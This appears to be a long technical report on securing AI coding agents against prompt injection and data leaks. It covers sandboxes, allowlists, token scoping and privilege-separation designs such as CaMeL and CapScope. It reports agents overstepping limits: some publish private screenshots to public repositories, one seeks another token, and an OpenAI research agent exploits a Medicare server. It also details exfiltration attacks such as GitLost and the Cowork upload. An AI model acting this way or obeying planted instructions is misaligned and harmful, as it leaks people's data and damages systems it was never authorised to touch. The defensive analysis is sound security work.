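GitLost met every part of the leak condition, as did the GitHub MCP demonstration of May 2025. The agent in the earlier case wrote to GitHub directly, while in GitLost a separate job did the writing. The private data still became public because staging limits the changes an agent can make, and GitLost exploited its read access.

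In SC World's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, Levi blames the leak on a mismatch between "where the agent's permissions live and where its inputs come from". The agent took input from a public repository but had access to private ones. Giving it access to the public repository alone would have removed the mismatch, and it could still have answered issues there.

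A designer who relies on an event as a sign of approval has to check that a person causes it. Strangers can file issues in a public repository but can't normally assign them, so a workflow that starts on assignment appears to require action by a member of staff. In Noma's test, a rule assigned the issue automatically and nobody looked at it.

Sources disagree about whether GitLost was a flaw in GitHub's product. Noma calls it a critical vulnerability. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* blames configuration in its headline, and Korben.info's *GitLost* adds, without giving a count, that very few organisations use this combination of settings. The leak did require a configuration change, because the token that GitHub gives each workflow run by default can't read the organisation's other private repositories, so someone has to supply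 a broader one.

But GitHub allowed that broader token in a workflow that anyone on the internet could start. GitHub's threat model is based on the assumption that an agent will misuse legitimate channels, and *Under the hood* mentions comments as a place where an agent might publish stolen secrets. A system built on that assumption should treat combining private read access with public write access as an error, or at least require the developer to confirm it.

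Korben.info reported that Noma had disclosed the flaw to GitHub, but that GitHub had not publicly confirmed a fix and the flaw had no entry in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities.

The October specification treats this kind of leak as a separate threat. GitHub now restricts data flow from private repositories to public places by default. A developer can switch the restriction off, but the compiler then rejects the workflow in strict mode and gives a warning otherwise. The specification describes this default as applying to "private workflows", whereas Noma's workflow ran in a public repository and read from a private one. A designer with a similar set-up should test the restriction before relying on it.

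Rojas also reports that the October release added isolation meant to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories, and that developers can require a reviewer before any write job runs. The narrower token is still the better safeguard for an agent that answers public issues, because it works even if a developer has turned off the other protections.

### Internal screenshots in public repositories

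Agents have also published private data without any hostile text prompting them to. *PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow on 29 September 2026, reports that agents doing ordinary work had put more than 13,000 internal images in public GitHub repositories. The images came from developers at over 300 organisations, including a leading AI company and several of the largest American firms.

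The developers had asked their agents to prove that a change to a user interface worked, and reviewers needed screenshots from before and after the change. GitHub accepts image uploads for pull requests only through a web browser, but the agents worked from the command line, so they put the images in a public repository.

At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots there that showed a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. Its security team had not noticed them because the repository was outside the manufacturer's GitHub organisation.

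Glow reproduced the behaviour using Claude Code with Opus 5 and a private test project, a version of Minesweeper. The agent worked out that reviewers would see broken images if it stored them in the private repository, so it created a public repository for them, overlooking who else could see them there. A single reproduction can't show how often agents do this, but it shows that a recent and capable model could come up with the idea by itself.

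At one software vendor, more than a dozen agents adopted the method within a week and saved it as a skill, a set of instructions that an agent loads for later jobs. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some showing features months from release. About a third of the affected organisations had developers using gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews, and in several large organisations the agent had found the tool on its own.

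The agents had to read the internal screens to do their job, but they could publish the images only because they used the developers' logins, which let them create repositories and upload files anywhere the developers could.

A company can't prevent these leaks through its own GitHub organisation alone. In 93% of cases, the images were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames, where the organisation's rules don't apply. An agent whose token only covered repositories chosen by the company could not have created a repository in a personal account. Finding leaks afterwards is difficult because most scanners read text, not images.

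In *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, Markovic (2026) reports Glow's advice that security teams, not individual developers, should control agents' settings, including whether agents can work unattended. Supervision would help only if the developer noticed that the new repository was public, which is easy to miss among commands that appear to be about attaching a picture.

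Reviewers still need the screenshots. If a designer blocks public uploads and provides no alternative, the agent may look for a workaround, as the PocketOS agent looked for another token. A typed tool that accepts an image and stores it where only people with access to the private repository can open it would meet the need. The harness would choose the location, so the agent would not decide who can see the file.

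### When a pull request runs code

A reviewer can reject an agent's pull request, but many projects build and test every pull request as soon as it opens. The agent's code then runs before anyone has read it, on a machine whose permissions may be quite different from the agent's.

Those machines often have credentials. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that GitHub workflows frequently use secrets to access cloud services and GitHub itself.

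Suppose hostile text in a ticket leads the agent to add harmful code to a test. When the agent runs the test in its sandbox, the code finds no secrets. The agent then opens a pull request, and the company's build job runs the same test with a database password in its environment. The harmful code can now read the password, and send it out if the build machine has open internet access, even though the agent never held the password or broke any of its own limits.

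A designer estimating an agent's blast radius should include the permissions of every job that will run the agent's code before a person has checked it. Even a carefully designed sandbox gives little protection if opening a pull request runs the same code on a machine with more access.

#### Builds without secrets

The most dependable remedy is to run tests on unreviewed code in a job that has a read-only token and no secrets. The tests for the sales report can use invented sales figures in a temporary database, so they need no real password. A few tests may have to contact a live service, and the company can run those after a reviewer has read the change.

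By default, GitHub withholds a repository's secrets from the build when a pull request comes from a fork, which is another user's copy of the repository. When an agent pushes a branch to the company's own repository, GitHub handles the branch like a colleague's work and makes the secrets available to the build jobs that use them. To keep the secrets out of those jobs, the designer can have the agent work from a fork, or attach the secrets to a deployment environment that accepts only jobs from the main branch.

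#### Protected branches

Reviewed code is merged into the main branch, and the company builds its releases from that branch with real credentials. GitHub's list of threats to repositories includes people approving and merging their own pull requests into an important branch, and people rewriting or deleting that branch's history. An agent with a broad token can do the same things.

A protected branch blocks direct pushes and requires approval from someone other than the author. For ticket 412, the agent may push to its own branch and open a pull request, but its identity must not have permission to approve or merge pull requests or change the protection rules. The company should also cancel an approval when new commits arrive, because otherwise the agent could get a harmless change approved and then add a harmful one.

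Review is weaker than the other limits here because it depends on the reviewer's attention. A reviewer can recognise an unexpected change to the payroll code in a fix for a sales report, but a subtle error in the report code is much harder to spot, particularly for someone who reads dozens of pull requests from agents a day.

#### Protected workflow files

Workflow files specify which commands the build system runs and which secrets it receives. If the agent can edit them, it can give the build more access or remove a check. GitHub separates permission to change these files from permission to change other code, at least for apps, so a designer can leave the workflow permission out of the agent's token. The write job can also reject any proposal that changes these files.

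In GitHub's example, the developer instructs the second model to look for changes to workflow files and to the scripts in a project's package settings. A fixed rule on file paths would detect these changes more reliably because it doesn't require a model to interpret them. The second model is better suited to cases that a path can't decide, such as whether a change to a permitted test file looks suspicious.

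Path rules can't cover everything a build executes, because the agent must be able to edit the report code and its tests. Protecting the workflow files prevents the agent from giving the build more secrets, but the build still needs to start without any.

The limits on staged writes are set in a workflow file, so an agent that could change the file might raise its limit from one comment to a thousand for the next run. GitHub stores a fingerprint of the settings when it compiles a workflow and checks it before each run, which detects tampering after compilation. The check doesn't detect changes if someone edits the source and compiles it again, so GitHub relies on branch protection and code review for that case.

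#### Files that later jobs reuse

A trusted job can also be attacked through files that an untrusted job left behind, as happened with the shared cache in the Cline compromise. GitHub now separates its workflows' stored memory by level of trust. Runs that read text from anyone can load what trusted runs have saved, but trusted runs never load what less trusted runs have saved. If a developer changes the trust settings, the workflow starts with an empty cache.

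Even the software that stages writes needs this precaution. In GitHub's system, the server that records the agent's proposals also prepares code changes, so it holds a GitHub token and runs Git in a folder where the agent can write. Git reads settings from such folders, and some settings can make it start other programs, so an agent could in principle leave settings there that the server would act on while holding its token.

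GitHub deals with this by using a list of folders fixed at compile time before it searches for any others. It reads only one setting from a folder until it has checked which repository the folder belongs to. GitHub acknowledges that a misled agent may still get the server to use the wrong folder for a permitted push. The push can reach only a permitted repository, but it may contain anything the agent has written, so branch rules and a reviewer are still needed.

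## Limiting files and network traffic

Typed tools and narrow tokens limit what an agent can do in a tracker or code host, but they don't restrict the code it runs. When the agent runs the tests for ticket 412, the tests and every package they load could read private files or contact outside servers. A sandbox restricts all of this code, whichever command started it.

### One command in a sandbox

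Suppose the agent runs a script that installs the missing package and then runs the report tests. In Claude Code's sandbox, which Anthropic documents in detail, the command runs like this under the default settings:

1. Claude Code starts the script under restrictions that the operating system enforces, using Seatbelt on a Mac or bubblewrap on Linux.
2. The script reads the report code. It could also read almost any other file that the developer can read.
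3. It writes the test results to the project directory or a temporary directory. The operating system refuses writes elsewhere.
4. It starts a package installer, which starts other programs. They all inherit the script's restrictions.
5. The installer tries to contact the package registry. It has no direct route to the network, so its request goes to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic.
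6. The proxy looks for the registry's hostname on the egress allowlist, the list of network destinations that code in the sandbox may contact. If the name is there, the proxy makes the connection.

The allowlist starts empty. In auto mode, the model lists the hosts a command needs, and the reviewing model reviews them along with the command. If it approves, only that command can reach those hosts. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the developer when a command needs a new host.

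Inheritance is essential because a test run can start dozens of programs that don't appear in the command the harness approved. The proxy is useful only if those programs can't bypass it. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes a prototype that set environment variables directing network traffic to a dead address. Many programs followed the variables, but any program could ignore them and open its own connection, so Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". OpenAI's redesign runs commands under a separate Windows account, and the firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from that account.

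Strict enforcement breaks some legitimate work. Most database drivers can't use Claude Code's proxy, so a test that needs a remote database fails even if the developer has permitted the database's address.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

If a sandbox limits only file access, code inside it can send out anything it can read. Hiding the developer's keys and personal files helps, but the agent still needs to read the report code, which is also private.

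With network limits alone, the code can't send data out itself, but it can change a file that another program will run later. For example, it could add a command to the shell startup file. That command would run outside the sandbox, with normal internet access, each time the developer opens a terminal. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* therefore treats both file and network limits as necessary.

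Some files inside the project directory need protection for the same reason. A command that could edit Claude Code's settings could give itself more permissions or add a hook, a script that the harness runs outside the sandbox at fixed points. The sandbox blocks writes to these settings, Git's configuration and hooks, and shell startup files, even in directories where the agent can otherwise write.

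A project can also contain hostile settings. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer reviewing a change downloaded a repository whose settings file defined a hook. Claude Code read the settings at startup and ran the hook before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before reading such settings.

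### What the defaults leave open

The table compares Claude Code's defaults for local commands, as of October 2026, with those that OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* gave for Codex in June.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off until the user turns it on | On |
| Files commands can read | Almost all, including credential files | Almost all |
| Files commands can write | Project and temporary directories | Project and temporary directories |
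| Network | No hosts until someone approves them | Off |
| If the user switches network access on | Still limited to approved hosts | Unrestricted, unless the user also turns on a proxy |

Both products leave most of the disk readable by default, partly because development tools keep their files in many places, but a designer can restrict access further. OpenAI's *Permissions* includes an example profile that denies access to the whole disk, then restores access to the project and a minimal set of system files that common tools need. Claude Code has a setting that stops commands from reading user files outside the working directories. Without that setting, somebody has to list each credential file to block, because Claude Code has no built-in list.

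Claude Code's sandbox can also fail open. If a required program is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can retry it outside with approval, and a saved rule that approves the command also approves the retry. Administrators can turn off both behaviours, and should do so for unattended work.

The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it, so a sandbox setting that stops shell commands from reading a password file doesn't stop the file-reading tool. The network allowlist doesn't limit the built-in tool for fetching web pages either, because separate permission rules govern the built-in tools. The sandbox also applies any permission rule that denies reading a file, so one such rule blocks the file for both the file-reading tool and sandboxed commands. Anthropic's *Choose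 a sandbox environment* says this sandbox is not enough by itself for fully unattended runs, and recommends putting the entire Claude Code process inside a boundary.

### The phishing exercise

Readable credentials were half of the problem in Anthropic's exercise of February 2026. A deceived employee gave Claude Code a harmful prompt, and Claude Code sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The email with the prompt looked like an ordinary request for help, and the prompt hid the theft among routine set-up steps.

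Because the instructions came from the user, the model's own defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor given the script would have done the same. Asking for approval would probably not have helped much, because the request would have gone to the employee who had just been persuaded to run the prompt.

A file limit or a network limit would have stopped the theft without anyone recognising the deception. However, Claude Code's default sandbox settings would have given only partial protection. They leave the credentials file readable, and in manual mode they prompt the user about unlisted hosts, but this user was already deceived. The designer needs to block access to the file and choose the strict setting that refuses unlisted hosts without asking. Doing both is worthwhile because an attacker can also collect data through a permitted host.

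The investigation created a further risk. Anthropic's staff shared the working prompt on Slack, the company's chat system, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. They added a marker to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Process sandbox, container or virtual machine

Claude Code's built-in sandbox is a process sandbox, which restricts programs running directly on the developer's computer. A container gives programs their own files and processes but uses the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel.

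| | Process sandbox | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the host | Kernel, and all files that the rules don't block | Kernel, and any folders the designer connects | Physical hardware, and any folders the designer connects |
| Set-up effort | Low | Medium to high | High |
| Delay at the start | Very small | Starting the container | Booting an operating system |
| What monitoring software on the host can observe | Individual programs and their actions | Usually the same, if the host runs Linux | One process, with nothing visible inside |

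According to guidance from the University of Cambridge, hostile code can escape from a container through a flaw in the shared kernel, and this has happened in practice. To escape from a virtual machine, the code must first break through separation enforced by the hardware.

This stronger separation also limits what the company's security staff can see. When businesses evaluated Claude Cowork, which runs code in a virtual machine, they asked why their monitoring software couldn't see inside. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. Containers on Mac and Windows laptops normally run inside a virtual machine too, so monitoring software has a similar problem with them. The agent's own logs can fill part of the gap. Codex, for example, can export a record of its tool calls and approvals, but OpenAI leaves this off by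 default.

Virtual machines can also be inconvenient enough that developers move things out of them. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside one, so if the machine failed to start, the user couldn't ask Claude what was wrong. Anthropic moved the agent's loop to the host and kept code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers out, because some needed to reach other programs on the user's computer. These servers now have the same access as any other installed software. OpenAI considered Windows' disposable virtual machine for Codex but rejected it because, Wiesen explains, Codex needs the developer's actual files and tools, and home editions of Windows don't include the feature.

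The choice of boundary matters less than what the designer puts inside it. If a virtual machine mounts the developer's home directory, code inside the machine can read the keys stored there without escaping it. Cowork mounts the folder the user selects and its own settings folder, and it can make a folder read-only or allow changes but not deletions. Software that enforces such a limit must resolve symbolic links before it checks a path, because a link inside a permitted folder can point to a file outside it.

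A container with one copy of the repository and no credentials would be reasonable for ticket 412. A virtual machine is worth the extra effort if the agent regularly runs code from strangers.

### Files the compiler may read and the agent may not

Each of these boundaries applies the same rules to every program inside it, so it can't let one program read a file while blocking another that the same agent started.

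*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent at the University of Iowa that works on a fluid simulation program. Some of the program's files contain unpublished or licensed scientific models. The compiler has to read those files to build the program, but the agent must not read them, because whatever it reads goes to the company that runs the language model. A sandbox doesn't prevent this, since the harness can't work without sending the model its context.

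Roy listed 15 ways the contents of a protected file could reach the agent and worked out which ones the project's controls would block.

| Control that refuses the route | Number of routes |
|---|---|
| Both the permission rules and the sandbox | 2 |
| The sandbox only | 7 |
| The permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

The five uncovered routes go through programs that the agent may legitimately start or call: the project's build script, its version history, an MCP server, a hook and the compiler, which can print source code as well as compile it. The container didn't block any route, because the protected files were in the project folder mounted in it.

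These counts come mostly from documentation and reasoning. Roy saw only two of the routes refused in practice and did not try the other 13, and no second person checked the classification. The counts also describe one project's settings, but the underlying difficulty is more general. The compiler runs under the agent's account as a descendant of the agent's shell, so it inherits the agent's restrictions. This stops a test from escaping the sandbox through a program it starts, but it also prevents the compiler from having access that the agent lacks.

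Adding more prohibitions didn't solve the problem. Over five weeks, the project's list of forbidden commands grew from 14 rules to 586. Successive revisions added 118, 13 and 4 new command names. The last revision added none, but it was still needed because 15 commands already on the list were blocked for a protected directory but not for a single protected file. The compiler route stayed open throughout. The controls also interrupted ordinary work. In 54 of 64 refusals over seven weeks, the harness rejected a whole line of chained commands because of one command in it.

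An administrator can configure Linux to give the compiler different file permissions from the program that starts it. This stops the agent from opening protected files directly, but the agent can still start the compiler and read its output. An ordinary user can instead set up a separate build service under a second account. That account holds the protected files and a build script that the agent can't edit. The agent submits a version of its code, and the service compiles it and returns a filtered result.

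It is difficult to decide what the filter should let through. Compiler errors usually quote the line that caused them, so a full error message can reveal protected code. But if the service returns only "passed" or "failed", the agent loses the information it needs to correct its mistakes. Roy's project accepts the error messages as a limited disclosure. The build service works best when the protected files rarely change and are separate from the code that the agent edits. In that case, a company may not need a live service, because it can compile the protected files once and give the agent the result. The compiled files still contain the models' numerical constants, so this approach also discloses some protected information.

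### The Claude Cowork leak

Network limits have a similar weakness, because a destination that is safe for one purpose may be unsafe for another. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a preview, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated the file-upload attack, which sent data through an address that Cowork was supposed to use. Willison (2026) covered it on 14 January in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

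In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents. The user uploads a file found online that appears to explain how to analyse such documents, and asks Cowork to use it. The file contains hidden instructions to upload the largest document to Anthropic's file storage with the attacker's API key, which would put the document in the attacker's account.

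The proxy checked only the destination, which was on the allowlist because Cowork can't work without it, so it allowed the upload. The document, a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, arrived in the attacker's account. Cowork didn't ask the user to approve anything.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for this demonstration. Opus 4.5 resists prompt injection better, but in another test it leaked customer records by the same route. The weakness was older than Cowork. Johann Rehberger had found it in the Claude chat service and reported it to Anthropic, which acknowledged the problem but had not fixed it.

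After the leak, Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a capability, meaning permission to use every function available at that address. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. When it allowed its own address, it also allowed uploads to any customer's account.

The fix allows only requests that carry the session's own token, so it checks the account as well as the destination. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere, because those fetches would be another way to send data out.

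Anthropic notes that the virtual machine and the other standard components worked, but that the proxy it had written itself failed. This suggests that designers should use established isolation software and spend their testing time on whatever they add to it.

### What other allowlist entries permit

A code host is one of the riskiest entries on a domain allowlist. An agent may need it only to fetch one repository, but the same service lets users create public repositories, post comments and push to any account they have a token for. The agents that published internal screenshots on GitHub used a destination that most companies would allow. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can enable data theft. Wildcards make an entry even broader. An example profile in OpenAI's documentation allows every subdomain of github.com, including the one programs use to create repositories.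 OpenAI cautions that its domain rules don't determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy.

Package registries accept uploads as well as downloads, and almost anyone can open an account. If code in the sandbox has a publishing token, even one that an attacker supplied, it could publish private files as a package.

An agent can leak data to a documentation site even if it only reads pages there. The site's operator sees which page the agent requests, and code can put data in that request. Some hosting services also give each customer a subdomain for documentation, so a wildcard allowlist entry for the service covers sites that an attacker can create.

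A proxy that checks only hostnames can't distinguish a download from an upload. Claude Code's proxy has this weakness by default because it doesn't decrypt traffic. It also relies on the hostname that the program supplies, and Anthropic acknowledges that code may be able to exploit this to reach hosts outside the allowlist. A company that needs a firmer limit has to run a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

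### Narrowing a permitted destination

Removing the sandbox's need to contact a host is better than adding the host to the allowlist. For ticket 412, typed tools outside the sandbox fetch the code, push the fix and post the comment, so code inside has no reason to contact the code host or the tracker. The sandbox needs network access only for the missing package and some documentation.

During a set-up phase with network access, Codex's cloud version installs the packages that the developer has specified. It then removes any secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts work. This works well for projects with stable requirements. But if the agent discovers halfway through that a package is missing, as on ticket 412, someone has to add it to the set-up and start again.

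When the agent does need a connection, a designer can narrow what it permits in several ways.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private mirror: a company's own copy of the packages it uses | Publishing to the public registry | Harmful packages that the mirror has copied |
| Read-only requests: the proxy refuses methods meant for sending data | Ordinary uploads and form submissions | Data placed in the address of a page |
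| Account check: the proxy accepts only the company's token | Uploads to an attacker's account | Anything the company's account can publish |
| Separate fetching service: another program gets the page and returns its text | Direct connections from the sandbox to the site | Hostile text in the page, and data in the requested address if the service fetches live pages |

A package mirror that holds only approved packages gives the most protection, but keeping it current takes work. Many mirrors instead fetch a package from the public registry the first time it is requested. Such a mirror accepts new harmful packages automatically. It also passes the requested names on to the registry, so code in the sandbox can send out small amounts of data in those names.

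Limiting an agent to read-only web requests works better for documentation sites than for code hosts. Each web request has a method, normally GET for reading and POST for sending, but Git uses POST even when it fetches code over the web. A rule that blocks all POST requests would therefore stop the agent from downloading a repository. The proxy also has to decrypt each request to read its method.

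A check on which account a request uses can also cover what the request does. According to Anthropic, a proxy in Claude Code's cloud version checks that a push is going to the permitted repository and branch before adding the real GitHub token. If the proxy checked only the token, harmful code in the sandbox could push to every repository the token covers.

The fetching service is most useful when it returns stored results instead of contacting the site. By default, Codex's web search uses an index that OpenAI maintains, so an attacker who runs a website doesn't receive the agent's requests. The index also reduces the agent's exposure to hostile pages, though OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted. It may lack very recent documentation. When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI restricts web fetches to this index, allows other traffic to expected destinations and requires approval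 for unfamiliar ones.

Even combined, these measures can't make a connection completely safe. Anthropic warns that any environment that allows outgoing traffic can still leak what the agent can read. This is a reason to keep unneeded files out of the sandbox even when the allowlist is short.

### Harm to outside systems

Outgoing connections can also harm the people at the other end. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI research agent broke into an Australian government website that provides statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in parliament.

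The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server through the server's public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file there. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's statement that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or personal information.

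The agent exploited a vulnerability to run code on that server, which no one had given it permission to do. A list of its tools and tokens would therefore have understated its blast radius. When a model can find such flaws, an estimate of the blast radius has to include every vulnerable system the agent can contact.

An allowlist would have protected the server only if it left the server out, and a designer might reasonably have included a source of public medical statistics. A fetching service that returned stored copies would have kept the agent from sending anything to the server, although it might not have had every table the agent wanted. A company also can't rely on a server's operator to notice the problem quickly. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs, but didn't email the Australian agency responsible for the server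 until 10 September, and the agency's staff first saw the message the next day.

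## Dividing access between agents and withdrawing it after use

The limits described so far apply to one agent for a whole job. When a single agent fixes ticket 412, it reads the customer's text while holding the permissions it needs later to change the report code and post a comment. A designer can divide the job between several agents, so that the agent reading the customer's text can do little harm if that text is hostile. The harness can also withdraw each permission after the step that needs it.

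### A reader and an actor

The simplest division uses two agents, a reader and an actor. The reader opens the ticket and any web pages. It may have a copy of the code, but it has no secrets and no permission to change anything that matters. The actor edits the code, pushes the fix and posts the comment. Neither agent meets the leak condition alone, because the reader can't send anything out and the actor never sees the ticket or anything else the customer wrote.

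Dividing access between a reader and an actor may not stop an attack if the reader can pass the actor any text. For example, a reader that summarises a hostile ticket in ordinary language may copy an instruction from it into the summary. The actor then reads that instruction just as it would have in the ticket.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, therefore let only four types of value cross: whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false answers, and choices from a list that the designer wrote in advance. Their bug-fixing agent has a fixed set of fields, which the reader might fill in like this for ticket 412:

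| Field | Type | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of bug | Choice from a list | Boundary error |
| Size of the fix | Choice of three | Small and local |
| File | Number in the repository's file list | 212 |
| Role of these lines | Choice from a list | Suspected source |
| First and last line | Whole numbers | 40, 58 |

The reader identifies the file by number because a path is text, and the reader could put a message in it. The harness numbers the files before the reader starts and later converts 212 back into a path.

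These fields locate the bug but don't explain how to fix it. A planner agent, which sees the fields and a clean copy of the code but not the ticket, writes three possible repair plans in ordinary language. A judge that has read the ticket compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one, so the actor can only receive a plan written by an agent that hasn't seen the ticket. Jacob and colleagues tested the design on 180 real bug reports, to which they had added an instruction to create an unrelated file, and the attack never succeeded.

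An attacker can fit very little information into the fields. With ten kinds of bug, a thousand files and line numbers up to a thousand, the kind, file and line numbers together carry about 33 bits, as much as five characters of text. Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists, because a long list of numbers could encode a message.

But the values can be false. A hostile ticket can get the reader to name the login code as the source of a fault in the sales report, and the actor will look for a bug in the login code. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading data from the attacks they defend against, so the actor still needs limits on which files it may edit, and someone has to review the change.

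### From Willison's two models to CaMeL

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a privileged model that has tools and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Between them, an ordinary program called the controller stores the quarantined model's output under a name such as $VAR1 and passes only the name to the privileged model. The privileged model can then have the controller display the output to the user without receiving the text itself. Willison allowed the controller to pass on the output directly if it is one of a fixed set of categories, which the controller can verify. He called his solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and worse to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

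Hiding the text protects the choice of action but not the data it uses. If the privileged model asks the controller to send a file to the address in $VAR2, a hostile document can supply that address. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) addresses this weakness. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL's privileged model writes a program from the user's request, and an interpreter runs it. The interpreter tags the values it stores. When the program calls a tool, the interpreter checks those values against policies written as ordinary code. An injection that reaches the quarantined model can change a value but can't issue instructions to the privileged model.

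Willison gives the example of a request to send Bob the document he asked for in the last meeting. Hostile text in the meeting notes might change which document the program selects, but a policy can still block the program from sending Bob a document he isn't entitled to see.

The tags can miss some leaks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which CaMeL fails to mark a value as tainted because the program doesn't take a particular branch. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses an agent with CaMeL-style tags and finds that refused requests can leak data too. An attacker who sees a refused request's arguments may learn about the private notes that influenced it, but the tool's name alone reveals nothing. A company that runs agents on a public code host should therefore keep the arguments of refused calls out of public logs.

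Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues collected six such designs, including Willison's and CaMeL's, in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (June 2025). All six follow the principle that after reading untrusted input, an agent must be unable to take any consequential action because of it. In the safest design they consider for coding agents, the actor sees outside code and documentation only as a formal list of functions, with names limited to 30 characters, for example. They acknowledge that the actor loses all explanations and examples. This could be a serious loss on ticket 412. If the date library's range function leaves out the last day, the actor would not see the explanation that is probably in the documentation.

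### Applying the split to code

A plan written in advance works for a request like the one about Bob's document, but it works poorly for debugging, where each step depends on the output of the last test. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that the two-model design can't handle tasks whose steps are given in the untrusted text. A ticket that lists the steps for reproducing a fault is close to this case.

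*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss on 232 debugging tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real GitHub issues. Every agent used GPT-5.2. The attacks were instructions to the agent to create or delete a file.

| Design | Bugs fixed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, no defence | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Reader and actor, nothing crosses | 0% | 0% |
| Reader and actor, hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 0% |

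When the reader sent nothing to the actor, the actor had the whole repository but no description of the fault, so it fixed nothing. Hints worked because the reader could follow the actor's progress and send only what the actor needed for its next step. A separate detector checked each hint for hostile instructions.

Because hints are free text, this design depends on the model in a way that fixed fields don't. Hu and colleagues assume that an attacker needs a long text to mislead a strong model. They tested this assumption with an attack tailored to the design. In a separate single-step test, the attack took complete control of the reader. In full runs, hostile hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the actor carried out the attacker's instruction in 11 of those, or 4.7% of all tasks. When the researchers reran those 11 tasks five times each, the attack never worked. This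 suggests that the successes were due more to chance than to a reliable method, but an attacker who can post to a public tracker can try repeatedly.

The test also treated the repository as trusted. The actor read files and command output directly, so a hostile comment in the source code would have reached it without passing through the reader.

### How CapScope assigns permissions

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) assumes that any agent may read something hostile, and limits what each agent can do afterwards. The paper's system, CapScope, runs on the open-source coding agent Pi. In the experiments, an orchestrator plans the repair and delegates the work, a runner runs the tests, a patcher edits the code and a verifier runs the tests again.

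Before any of these agents opens a file, CapScope gives a language model the user's request and the names of the project's files. The model predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and sets it as the limit on permissions for the whole task. When the orchestrator delegates a step, it proposes permissions for the sub-agent, and the harness grants only those within the limit. Progent instead lets a model propose new rules during the task.

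CapScope writes a capability as Cap[*e*, φ], where *e* is an effect (Read, Write or Exec, which runs a command) and φ is a test that the call's arguments must pass. A Read or Write test checks whether the path lies under a given folder. An Exec test checks how the command begins, and applies to each part of a chained command separately. Three rules govern the capabilities. In the table, *D* is the ceiling and Σ is the set one agent holds.

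| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| MINT | If P(I) = C, then D becomes D ∪ C | A trusted policy P turns the trusted input I, meaning the request and the file names, into capabilities C and adds them to the ceiling |
| DERIVE | Σ = {c′ ∈ C′ : c′ ⪯ c for some c ∈ D} | Of the capabilities C′ proposed for a sub-agent, it receives those no broader than one in the ceiling |
| INVOKE | t(a) runs only if some Cap[e, φ] ∈ Σ has e = eff(t) and φ(a) true | Tool t runs with arguments a only if the agent holds a capability for that tool's effect and the arguments pass its test |

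Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a login module whose tests are failing, and someone has tampered with one of the test files.

1. MINT creates a ceiling with three capabilities: reading anything in the project, writing anything under `src/`, and running the test program `pytest` or a type checker.
2. DERIVE gives the runner Cap[Read, under `tests/`] and Cap[Exec, starts with `pytest`]. Both fit within the ceiling, and neither permits writing.
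3. The runner requests `pytest`. INVOKE finds a matching capability, so the tests run. Their output includes an instruction to replace the signing key in `src/auth/keys.py` with a key that the attacker knows.
4. The runner follows the instruction and requests a write to that file. The tool's effect is Write, Σ contains no capability for Write, and the harness refuses.

A single policy for the whole task would have allowed this write, because the repair requires edits to files under `src/`. A blocklist of dangerous files and commands would probably have allowed it too, since `keys.py` looks like any other source file. CapScope blocks it because it grants write permission to the patcher, not to the agent that read the hostile output.

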